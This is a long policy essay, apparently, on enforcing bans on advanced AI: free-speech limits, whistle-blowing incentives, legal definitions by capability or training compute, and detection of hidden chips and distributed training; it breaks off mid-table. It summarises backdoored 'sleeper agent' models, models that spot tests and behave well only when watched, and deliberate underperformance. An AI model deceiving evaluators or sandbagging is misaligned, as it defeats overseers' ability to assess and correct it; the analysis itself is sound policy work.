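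Warren's main reason was what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly silenced the magazine, the mistake could be corrected later, but wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Soares defend an early ban on AI in the same way. But this argument can justify almost any censorship if the imagined disaster is large enough. Warren limited it by requiring evidence, and he had sworn statements from the secretaries of state and defence and from Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the bomb.

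The injunction lasted about six months. According to *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an encyclopedia article from Middle Tennessee State University, government physicists wrote to a senator to point out where the information was already in print. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers published it. A private citizen, Charles Hansen, then worked out the secret and sent it to another senator, and a newspaper printed that letter too. The government gave up, and Morland's article appeared in November. The Progressive's editors wrote that the attempt to suppress the article had disclosed far more technical information than the article did.

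Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply these cases to AI. They support controls on dangerous research, but expect courts to treat a classification scheme as a classic prior restraint. The government would then have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A paper on cheaper training would rarely meet that test, because someone else must still raise the money, buy the chips and build the system. Building a bomb from Morland's article would also have taken much more work, but Warren blocked its publication anyway, and no higher court reviewed his decision. A law that punished researchers after publication would avoid the rule against prior restraint, though prosecutors would still have to justify it under the First Amendment.

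The parameters of a trained model are probably easier to control than papers. An essay in Lawfare argues that parameters work only as instructions to a machine, whereas people use source code to communicate. Mark and Scher also think parameters are unprotected, but they overstate their support by saying that the judges in Bernstein ruled out protection for code that only machines read, a question the judges expressly left open.

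Elon Musk's xAI has already sued California on free-speech grounds over a law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law but warned that xAI might still win, LawAI reports. A ban on publication would certainly be open to challenge on the same grounds.

A research ban would be easier to defend in court in Britain. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects speech but allows restrictions that are necessary for national security, and British courts usually defer to ministers on that subject.

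### Warnings that nobody writes down

ControlAI's draft would have courts consider any failure to act on warnings or test results when deciding whether a developer was reckless. An engineer who writes a memo about an alarming test therefore creates evidence against her director, and against herself if she stays on the project. Not running the test is the easiest way to avoid creating such evidence. The draft partly addresses this by making it reckless to ignore a risk that a reasonable expert would have considered, so a laboratory that stopped testing would not be safe from prosecution. But developers would still be tempted to test quietly and discuss the results only in person.

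Aviation offers some evidence of how much people hide when they fear punishment. In 2001 Denmark began to guarantee air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from penalties if they reported their own mistakes, except in serious cases. Their reports rose from about 15 the year before to more than 900 in the first year. Nearly all those incidents would previously have gone unrecorded, though the increase doesn't prove that flying became safer.

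Biologists have had the opposite experience. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, who studied plague at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of the bacteria were missing, and dozens of FBI agents arrived. A jury acquitted him of most of the charges connected with plague but convicted him on 47 counts, nearly all about research contracts, and he went to prison for two years. Other scientists could easily conclude that it was safer not to report such problems.

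ControlAI tried to prevent this with its rules on self-reporting and whistle-blowing, which would also make retaliation a crime. But whistle-blowers would be immune only from prosecution "under this Part", which covers enforcement, and the offence of developing superintelligence is in a different part of the bill. Under a literal reading, an engineer who reported her own laboratory might be safe from a charge of hiding records but still face a charge of developing superintelligence, which carries a life sentence. This is probably a slip, and replacing "Part" with "Act" would correct it.

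A ban could also stop research that makes AI safer. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The models kept doing this after the usual safety training. Learning this required making a deceptive model, and under the American bill a system that deceives people has a precursor trait. Under the British draft, inspectors could test a model in secret and forbid the company to keep the detailed results. That would make it harder to train a model just to pass the tests, but the company's safety staff would not learn exactly what had gone wrong.

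The best comparison is again with dangerous germs. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress restricted who could handle certain germs and added criminal penalties. Dias and colleagues (2010) found that American research on anthrax and Ebola continued, but that each paper cost two to five times as much. Some of that rise probably came from the large increase in funding rather than from the rules. A ban on AI could likewise allow licensed research on models too weak to be dangerous, although Nora Belrose would say that weak models teach researchers too little.

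Some researchers would leave the country. When President Bush limited federal money for research on embryonic stem cells in 2001, Roger Pedersen, a leading figure in the field, moved from San Francisco to Cambridge, but there was no mass departure. Those scientists risked losing grants, not going to prison. Researchers who leave can take valuable knowledge with them. In a much harsher case, the Nazis dismissed Jewish scientists, and American patents in the émigré chemists' fields then rose by 31 per cent, according to *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014). No country has imprisoned anyone for building a frontier model, so there is no direct evidence of what AI researchers would do. Unlike the chemists, they would also need to move somewhere with enough chips to continue their work.

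### Sanctions short of prison

A licensing system punishes people by withdrawing permission to work. Mark and Scher suggest three American models: approval of aircraft designs, staged trials of medicines, and the separate permits that a nuclear power station needs for construction and operation. They think courts would accept such a system for AI if Congress clearly authorised it, but worry that regulators would be too slow. Individuals can also hold licences. Everyone who operates the controls of an American nuclear reactor needs one, and can lose it without a criminal trial. Licensing suits those who want to slow AI down better than those who want a total ban, because a regulator that issues licences has to approve some of the work.

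Professional bans would work under either policy. A British court can disqualify someone from running a company for up to 15 years. China imprisoned He Jiankui and barred him for life from work in assisted reproduction. He later moved into gene therapy, which may be a good outcome, since he continued his career without the work that had caused the trouble. An AI researcher under a similar ban could work on medical imaging. The threat of a ban would deter founders less if they were already rich, and a ban by one country would not stop a foreign laboratory from hiring them.

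Civil liability makes a company pay for the harm it does, but no company could pay for a catastrophe. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a larger one was possible. If an escaped agent did $10 million of damage and there had been a one in 10,000 chance that it would kill a million people, the developer would pay for both the damage and 100 expected deaths. Courts would struggle to estimate such chances. Some legislators want to limit liability instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect frontier developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

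There is better evidence for rewarding whistle-blowers. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied large frauds and found that employees exposed 41 per cent of those in American health care, where informers can claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14 per cent in industries without such rewards. An AI researcher who reports an employer may give up shares worth millions, so the reward would have to be large.

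An amnesty can turn members of a secret project against each other. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised not to prosecute the first company in a price-fixing cartel to confess, or its employees if they cooperate. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) estimated that the policy raised the rate of detection by about 62 per cent and cut the formation of new cartels by 59 per cent. But the policy works because the other members face prison. Opponents of prosecution therefore cannot simply replace prison with amnesty, though they could keep the threat of prison for directors and offer amnesty to everyone below them.

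Governments could also pay AI workers to do other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and its allies funded civilian research by former weapons scientists so that they would not sell their skills. Ball and Gerber surveyed about 600 Russian scientists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). Roughly a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those who had received Western grants were less willing to go. Grants of that size would not tempt many people away from a frontier AI laboratory, where pay is far higher than it was in Russian institutes in the 1990s.

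## Whether the forbidden AI can be defined in law

Whatever the penalty, someone has to decide whether a particular system is forbidden. Legislators can define the forbidden AI by the disaster it could cause, by its abilities, or by the amount of computing used to build it. People fear the disaster, but only the amount of computing can be measured before the system exists.

### Defining it by the disaster

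*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises campaigners who want to ban AGI and define it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. Its author, a lawyer who works with Europe's AI rules, argues that a law against an outcome applies only after the outcome has happened, and extinction would leave nobody to enforce it. Other laws apply earlier; European regulators, for example, can fine a company for weak data security even if nobody has stolen any data. The lawyer wants AI law to similarly name precursors, such as a system's ability to copy itself without help, and to hold developers liable for them regardless of intent.

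The two bills avoid this exact mistake because they refer to what a system is able to do, so prosecutors would not have to wait until it had done it. But they would have to prove the ability beyond reasonable doubt, and nobody has an agreed way to show that a computer program could overpower an army. Experts would testify for both sides, and the defence could argue that the system lacked this ability because the police had been able to enter the data centre and switch it off. If a system really met the definition, the case might never reach trial, because the system might be able to stop the police from shutting it down.

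The lawyer argues that a fuzzy definition is more dangerous in a ban on AGI than in the laws where courts handle such definitions all the time. If a court confuses murder with manslaughter, the result is tragic but civilisation survives. Companies are also good at staying just inside vague rules. The lawyer suggests that multinationals legally avoid perhaps 80 per cent of what tax law was meant to achieve, and that a ban on AGI avoided to the same extent would be useless. The lawyer expected a ban to resemble the EU's AI Act, with fines that companies could treat as a business cost. The American and British bills threaten prison instead, but that gives directors even more reason to get expert advice on exactly what the law allows.

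The essay's model is nuclear arms control, which uses figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. These figures are less like criminal prohibitions than the essay implies. The first two are amounts whose loss international inspectors must be able to detect, and the missile figures come from a voluntary arrangement among exporting countries. The figures do show that rival governments can agree on a number. However, the amount of plutonium in a simple bomb has changed little since 1945, while the computing needed for a given level of AI falls every year.

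Several readers disagreed with the essay. One said that most proposed bans already use measurable limits, and that Yudkowsky and Soares would bar anyone from privately owning more than eight of the most advanced chips. The lawyer conceded that the original claim was too broad. Another reader pointed out that a slogan doesn't have to be worded like a statute. Campaigners for the American assault weapons ban of 1994 used a short name, while the law itself listed particular models, features and magazines that held more than ten rounds.

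A third reader used the same law against the essay. Many of the features the law listed were cosmetic, and some ordinary hunting rifles are more powerful than the weapons Congress banned, so the law was precise but missed much of the danger. This is the best of the replies because it applies to the lawyer's own remedy. A list of forbidden AI abilities could also be clear but name the wrong ones.

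Somebody else suggested starting with a deliberately too broad definition and narrowing it as researchers learn more, since AI keeps improving while people look for a perfect one. The lawyer agreed that nobody could wait for a perfect definition. But a broad definition that is acceptable in a licensing rule is harder to defend when the penalty is 20 years in prison.

### Defining it by ability

The American bill's list of precursor traits attempts the kind of law the essay asks for. Reason objects that the list describes AI that companies already use. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and when the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI." By the sponsors' account, then, frontier laboratories are already making what the bill would outlaw, and they would be guilty because of what a later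 system might do.

Reason accepts that people could argue about "greatly", and the evidence it cites from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that such arguments could last a long time. METR had unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic used its right to remove confidential information to cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the report. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. A court could force Anthropic to hand the evidence over, but it would still be ambiguous.

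The sponsors may not see any of this as a flaw. "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" Sanders told Cappelletti. Stan reports that Sanders also said people racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease up on the accelerator. The bill's supporters include an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks the present course will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Someone who believes that would be glad to outlaw the current models.

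Judging by the rest of the bill, the drafters probably meant to stop the next generation of models but described the current one. If the permanent ban on precursors covered every frontier model, almost nothing would be left to charter once the pause ended. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders also described an agency that would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles, which implies that such systems would continue to exist. The drafters could fix the first trait by limiting it to systems that do research without human direction, as ControlAI's draft does with its rather vague test of "material autonomy".

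Some of the other traits are broad too. For example, a poker program that bluffs deceives people. A judge would probably rule that the program isn't banned because bluffing at cards could not lead to superintelligence, but that ruling would still depend on the vaguest words in the bill.

Even a well-chosen ability can be hard to detect. A test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do, and a model that fails a hacking test may pass it later with better tools. Testing is also how an honest developer would discover that a new model was illegal, and the developer would then knowingly possess it. Such a law therefore needs a grace period in which the developer can report the model and either delete it or remove the ability.

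Models can also recognise some tests. METR's *Notes* describe a study from November 2026 that examined 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like bait. A model that behaves honestly whenever a situation looks like a test of its honesty could pass a legal test for deception and still deceive people elsewhere. Tests of capability are more reliable, unless the model deliberately does badly.

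### Defining it by training operations

Defining the forbidden AI by the number of operations used to train it gives developers more warning than any other definition. They can calculate the number before training starts, because it depends on the size of the model and the amount of text. An engineer charged with exceeding a limit of 10²⁵ operations could hardly claim that she had no way of knowing.

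But the number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to its ability. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because the company focused on refining a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Harmless systems can also need a lot of computing. ESM3, a model of proteins published in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations, and a successor ten times larger would reach the American bill's limit. The largest training runs have probably already passed that limit, using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

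The bigger difficulty is that researchers keep finding ways to do more with each operation. If methods become g times as efficient every year, then after t years a developer can match a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today with only

10²⁵ / gᵗ

operations. Several estimates put g at about three or four, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out. With g = 3, two years reduce the requirement by a factor of nine, to about 1.1 × 10²⁴. A law that still had its limit at 10²⁵ would then permit models that would have needed 9 × 10²⁵ operations when it passed.

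The newest published estimate is slightly lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four measurements and estimates that efficiency rises by 0.92 log points a year, which is a factor of about 2.5. However, its main measurement is the fall in the cost of running a model that reaches a given score on a science exam, while a legal limit on training depends on the cost of training one.

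Two slightly older estimates that focus on training are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is ten times a year, though he says it might change from day to day. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly developers can reproduce a level of ability that somebody has already reached. It finds gains of 16 to 60 times a year in recent models and forecasts about 20 for the following year.

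| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year (range) | Operations needed after two years to match 10²⁵ today (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Round figure | 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | 2.5 (1.5 to 7.5) | 1.6 × 10²⁴ (4.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²³) |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10 (2 to 50) | 10²³ (2.5 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²¹) |
| MIRI, December 2025 | 20 (2 to 200) | 2.5 × 10²² (2.5 × 10²⁴ to 2.5 × 10²⁰) |

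A run of 10²⁵ operations takes nine and a half months on 1,000 of the chips described earlier. After two years at Tadepalli's rate, an equivalent run would take about six and a half weeks on the same chips. At Epoch AI's rate, it would take three days, or about a year on only eight chips.

MIRI's kind of measurement is the most relevant to a limit meant to keep people from reproducing a level of AI that already exists, but it is also among the least reliable. Outsiders have to guess how much compute most companies used, and developers sometimes tune their models to the tests that researchers use to compare them. Ho says that relaxing a single statistical assumption could change some estimates almost tenfold.

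The rate may be lower for small projects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new methods in small experiments and found that some of the most important improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. At 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of progress might improve efficiency by a factor of only 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the field as a whole. Someone trying to hide a small run would therefore gain less than the headline rates imply.

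But most of the data come from before February 2026, when the acceleration that METR found at OpenAI began, so these estimates may already be too low.

### What a limit on training leaves out

Refining a model can make it much more capable with relatively few operations, and it is harder to decide how to count them when a second company does the refining. Under European guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Someone who used a tenth of that computing to make a model much better at hacking would stay below the threshold. A criminal law could instead add the original operations to the new ones, but then a hospital that adapted a large model to summarise patients' notes would also exceed the limit.

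Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique known as distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance and needed 3 per cent of the computing. At that ratio, a copy of a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train would need 3 × 10²³. Distillation requires an existing model to learn from, so it wouldn't by itself produce a model better than the best one available. But it would let developers who stay below the computing limit catch up with models that were trained before the ban or in a country without one, perhaps by paying for an ordinary subscription and saving the answers.

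The third gap is the computing done when a model is used. Many models give better answers if they reason for longer, or if they make many attempts and a program selects the best. If a model with a trillion parameters makes 1,000 attempts at a problem and writes 100,000 tokens each time, it uses 2 × 10²⁰ operations, at two operations per parameter for each token. This is 50,000 times less than the limit, and none of it counts as training. Peter Barnett of MIRI warns that if such methods make a model dangerous, governments might have to monitor how people use chips to run models as well as to train them. He adds that really dangerous amounts of reasoning may need large clusters, which inspectors would be watching anyway.

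### Measuring prediction instead of computing

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should base shared safety standards on another measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Better algorithms reduce the loss even when the number of operations stays the same, so this limit would not loosen every year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks loss is a much better guide than compute, because greater efficiency seems to explain a large part of the recent acceleration.

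Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but sees drawbacks. He points out that loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Models with similar loss can therefore differ greatly in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. If the law limited only loss, companies would have a strong incentive to invest in reinforcement learning.

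Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI used its own private code, which no other company can use. Governments would need a common sample and would have to keep it secret. Otherwise, a developer could train on similar material to get a low loss from a fairly weak model, or avoid such material to make a strong model look weak. The measure may work well among companies that want to cooperate, but it would be much easier to manipulate in a criminal case.

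### Repairing the definitions

Legislators could write a falling limit into the law. If they expected efficiency to rise 2.5 times a year, they would divide the limit by 2.5 every year, which would lower it from 10²⁵ operations to about 10²³ after five years. Developers could look up the limit for any date, so the law would remain fairly predictable. But if efficiency really rose tenfold a year, 10²³ operations would by then do what 10²⁸ do today, and the law would permit models a thousand times beyond the original limit. If legislators expected a tenfold yearly rise and efficiency rose only 2.5 times a year, the law would after five years be a thousand times stricter than they intended.

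If the limit falls over time, lawmakers must also decide what to do with models that were legal when trained. If the law forbids possessing them, products that were legal a year earlier become illegal to keep. If it exempts them, people can go on refining them and copying from them.

A regulator could correct such mistakes as evidence came in, and could add new abilities to a list of precursors. Drug law works this way because chemists can slightly alter a banned molecule and sell the result. The American government can temporarily outlaw a new drug on 30 days' notice, and the Supreme Court upheld that power in 1991. The people bound by such a list have to keep checking it, and an addition could come in the middle of a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Applying each addition only to runs that start afterwards would be fairer, but companies that heard about it in advance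 would hurry to start runs before it took effect.

After years of banning drugs one by one, Britain in 2016 banned the supply of almost anything that affects the mind, with exceptions for alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and a few others. Lawyers and officials then argued about whether the ban covered laughing gas and poppers. Defining AI by its effects would lead to similar but more expensive disputes.

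The third remedy is to test models and set the legal threshold far enough below the level that worries people to allow for whatever refinement and better tools might add later. If legislators wanted no model to score above 170 on the scale Lorica uses, and refinement could add 22 points, as it apparently did for o3, they would have to stop any model that scored above 148 before refinement. That would outlaw many models that would never have become dangerous.

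Ruling out a rare failure also takes a lot of testing. If a model behaves safely in all of 100 independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about 3 per cent of the time. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 trials, they would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, in conditions that the model could not distinguish from real use. Secret tests, which the British draft would allow, are harder to train for but leave honest developers unsure whether their models comply.

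The EU's AI Act combines a threshold with judgments about what a model can do. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the extra duties should not apply, and the European Commission can impose them on a smaller model because of its capabilities. A prohibition could use the same structure and reserve prison for training above the limit without permission and for continuing after a written order to stop. An engineer would then know whether she was committing a crime. But someone could legally build a superintelligence below the limit if they finished before the regulator noticed the project.

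## Whether secret AI work could be detected and stopped

A limit on training is only useful if someone can detect violations. Today's largest training runs need so many scarce chips and so much electricity that governments could probably find an undeclared one. They would have much more trouble finding a project a tenth or a hundredth of that size, and better algorithms keep making small projects more capable.

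### Why enforcement starts with the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre, or halt production if tracking failed, because few companies make the chips and their key components. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips. The Dutch firm ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC uses those machines to make about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and it also dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory on any scale. China is building its own supply chain, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect the industry to stay concentrated for some years.

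The usual unit for counting chips is the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. A newer chip counts as the number of H100s needed to match its speed. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. A site that size needs transmission lines and cooling equipment that satellites can easily see.

### What the draft treaty would require

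The most detailed plan comes from MIRI's technical governance team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues kept the same limits in the version they presented at a conference in 2026.

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
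| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Refining an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Other training that uses more than 10²² operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
| Keeping chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory | Only at a declared and monitored site |

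The limit for new models is a tenth of the threshold for the American bill's pause and lower than the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024. Officials could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few people would break the cluster rule by accident. Owners would keep their chips but have to house them at declared sites within 120 days. They would then have to update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic given the timeline in the draft's own appendix. Officials would be expected to find clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and those above 100 by day 100, but would have two years to find the smallest.

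Under the draft treaty, a country that suspected another of cheating could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft cites as its model, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Even so, no country has ever requested a challenge inspection under that convention. The draft partly makes up for the veto by letting both powers run their own intelligence operations and forbidding them to hide anything from each other's satellites.

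The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods for general AI, more efficient chips, and ways to train a model across scattered sites. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough to track. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 methods for checking compliance with such rules. The hardest case to detect is a handful of people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues admit that intelligence agencies might miss them.

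### Which methods of checking work now

| Method | What governments could do now | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Follow sales records and track new chips | A full record of chips already sold |
| Satellite images | Find sites above about 10 megawatts | A way to recognise smaller sites |
| Electricity records | Pick out large, steady users | A way to tell chips from other steady loads |
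| Inspectors and cameras | Count chips at declared sites and confirm that they are off | Access to sites nobody has declared |
| Devices on chips | Very little | Two to five years of development |
| Checks on what chips are computing | Simple checks, with inspectors present | Methods that protect secrets and resist cheating |
| Informants | Offer protection, asylum and rewards | Any guarantee that somebody will talk |

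The 10-megawatt figure for satellites corresponds to about 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten take it from an analysis by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognised every data centre above that size in his sample and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, but differences in cooling equipment help explain the result. A building with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling towers, which are rare on buildings of its size. A building with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

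Electricity records have a similar weakness. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 such mines, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts.

Devices on chips could make registers far more reliable. In one proposal, a server at a known place sends the chip an encrypted question. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives after t seconds shows that

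distance ≤ speed of light × t / 2

If a chip replies to a signal within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,500 km from the sender. That would show that a chip sold to a company in Singapore had not gone to Beijing. Other proposals would make each chip stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a licence. Existing chips lack these features, and their owners could refuse to install an update that added them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop devices that could resist tampering by a government. Until then, they would keep inspectors inside data centres or have the chips switched off.

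Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing, because the treaty allows people to run old models but not to train large new ones. Training normally needs much faster links between chips than running a model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing old models to run. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research in which large-scale training worked with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, which makes slow cables a poor safeguard. Inspectors could instead repeat a sample of a company's declared calculations and compare the results.

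Informants could expose a secret AI project even if it were split between small sites, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources as highly feasible within a year. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 87 per cent with 100 staff and 18 per cent with ten.

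In practice, secret projects choose loyal people and frighten the rest. After signing the treaty against biological weapons in 1972, the Soviet Union secretly built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions but learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The treaty had no inspectors, which presumably made the programme easier to hide, but the case shows how long a closed state can keep a large project secret.

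### Chips that have already gone missing

Even a perfect register of new chips would not account for the old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house only about 15 per cent of the chips, though it was looking only for the largest sites.

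Some of the missing chips are probably in China, despite American export controls. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country by late 2025. On 8 December 2026 American prosecutors charged a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Sam Shao, with using front companies to send Nvidia servers to China (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). Some of the alleged customers had ties to the Chinese military. Farrell's *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (2026) puts the value in the billions. In a separate case, prosecutors accuse the owner of a California technology company of smuggling $300 million worth of servers to China (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

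*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses prices that come to about $41,000 for an H100 and its share of a server. At that price, $300 million would buy about 7,300 chips, and $1 billion about 24,000. The actual number of chips may be lower because smugglers charge extra and newer chips cost more.

According to the December indictment, the smugglers set up replica servers to satisfy American inspectors after the real ones had gone to China. If this is true, inspectors would need to do more than count servers. They would need to switch them on and check the chips' identities electronically.

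A treaty would not necessarily fail in the same way as these cases. China has had little reason to enforce American export controls, but under a treaty its own police would be looking for unregistered chips. That would help against private smugglers, but not if the Chinese government was hiding the chips itself. Hidden chips would also lose value, because AI chips are typically useful for only a few years.

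### How large a hidden project could be

The draft treaty's appendix calculates how quickly a cluster of a given size would reach the 10²⁴ limit. It assumes that the chips use low-precision arithmetic, which makes each about two and a half times as fast as the chip described earlier. The last column extends the calculation to 10²⁶ operations, which the largest companies have already passed.

| H100s in one place | Power | How easily outsiders could find it | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
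|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | Hard to hide | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Visible to satellites unless somebody hides it | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Looks like an ordinary commercial building | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Fits in a container | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | About 0.02 MW | Legal and unmonitored | 2 years | 200 years |

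A private group would have difficulty carrying out a large training run in secret. The police can demand sales records, question the technicians who install cooling systems, and pose as black-market buyers. A country could therefore enforce a ban on large training runs fairly well within its own borders, at least while such runs need thousands of chips.

A government that wanted to cheat could hide more chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could confidently rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be hard to conceal. The state could put the chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that some industrial sites could hide 20,000 chips drawing about 30 megawatts. A state could also generate its own power, since the reactors on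 some aircraft carriers can produce more than 100 megawatts. Others have suggested hiding chips on the seabed, although *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody has shown underwater sites could be large enough to train frontier models.

With 20,000 H100s, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about two months. Companies have already done runs of roughly this size, so another would be a serious violation but would not necessarily produce anything new. Overtaking existing models would also require chips for experiments and failed attempts, which could take far longer than the final run.

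Splitting the chips between factories makes each group harder to notice but gives inspectors more chances to find one. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* finds fewer than a thousand sites where 2,000 chips would account for less than a fifth of the power. Suppose there are 1,000 such sites and a state puts 2,000 chips in each of ten. Inspectors would have about an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one group if they visited 20 sites at random, and about a 65 per cent chance if they visited 100. A tip from an informant or a suspicious electricity record would improve their chances.

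How high the chance needs to be depends on what the cheater hopes to gain. A rational government will obey only if

chance of detection > gain / (gain + penalty)

where the gain and the penalty are measured on the same scale. If a successful secret project is worth four times as much as the penalty would cost, the chance of detection must exceed 80 per cent. A government that expected superintelligence to give it permanent supremacy might not be deterred by any realistic figure.

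*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a pause in which countries stop advancing AI but keep adding computing power. A rival that is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up in secret could do it in 4.4 months once it had as much computing power as the leader. If inspectors are equally likely to discover the project in any given month, a 95 per cent chance of finding it within 12 months requires a rate of about 0.25 discoveries a month. The same chance within 4.4 months requires about 0.68, or 2.7 times as much monitoring. A pause that lets companies keep building data centres would therefore become harder to enforce every year. The draft treaty would allow limits on chip production for this reason.

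### Training spread over many small sites

Chips in a data centre normally exchange results after every step of training, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods give each site its own copy of the model, which it trains for perhaps 20 steps before compressing the changes and sending them over the internet. The sites then average their results. Rahman, who works at MIRI, simulated a developer who uses this method to evade MIRI's own treaty. In the simulation, each site has no more computing power than 16 H100s and an ordinary 100-megabit internet connection, and training lasts about two years.

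| Operations performed | Sites | Cost of hardware | Operations an efficient single site would need for the same quality |
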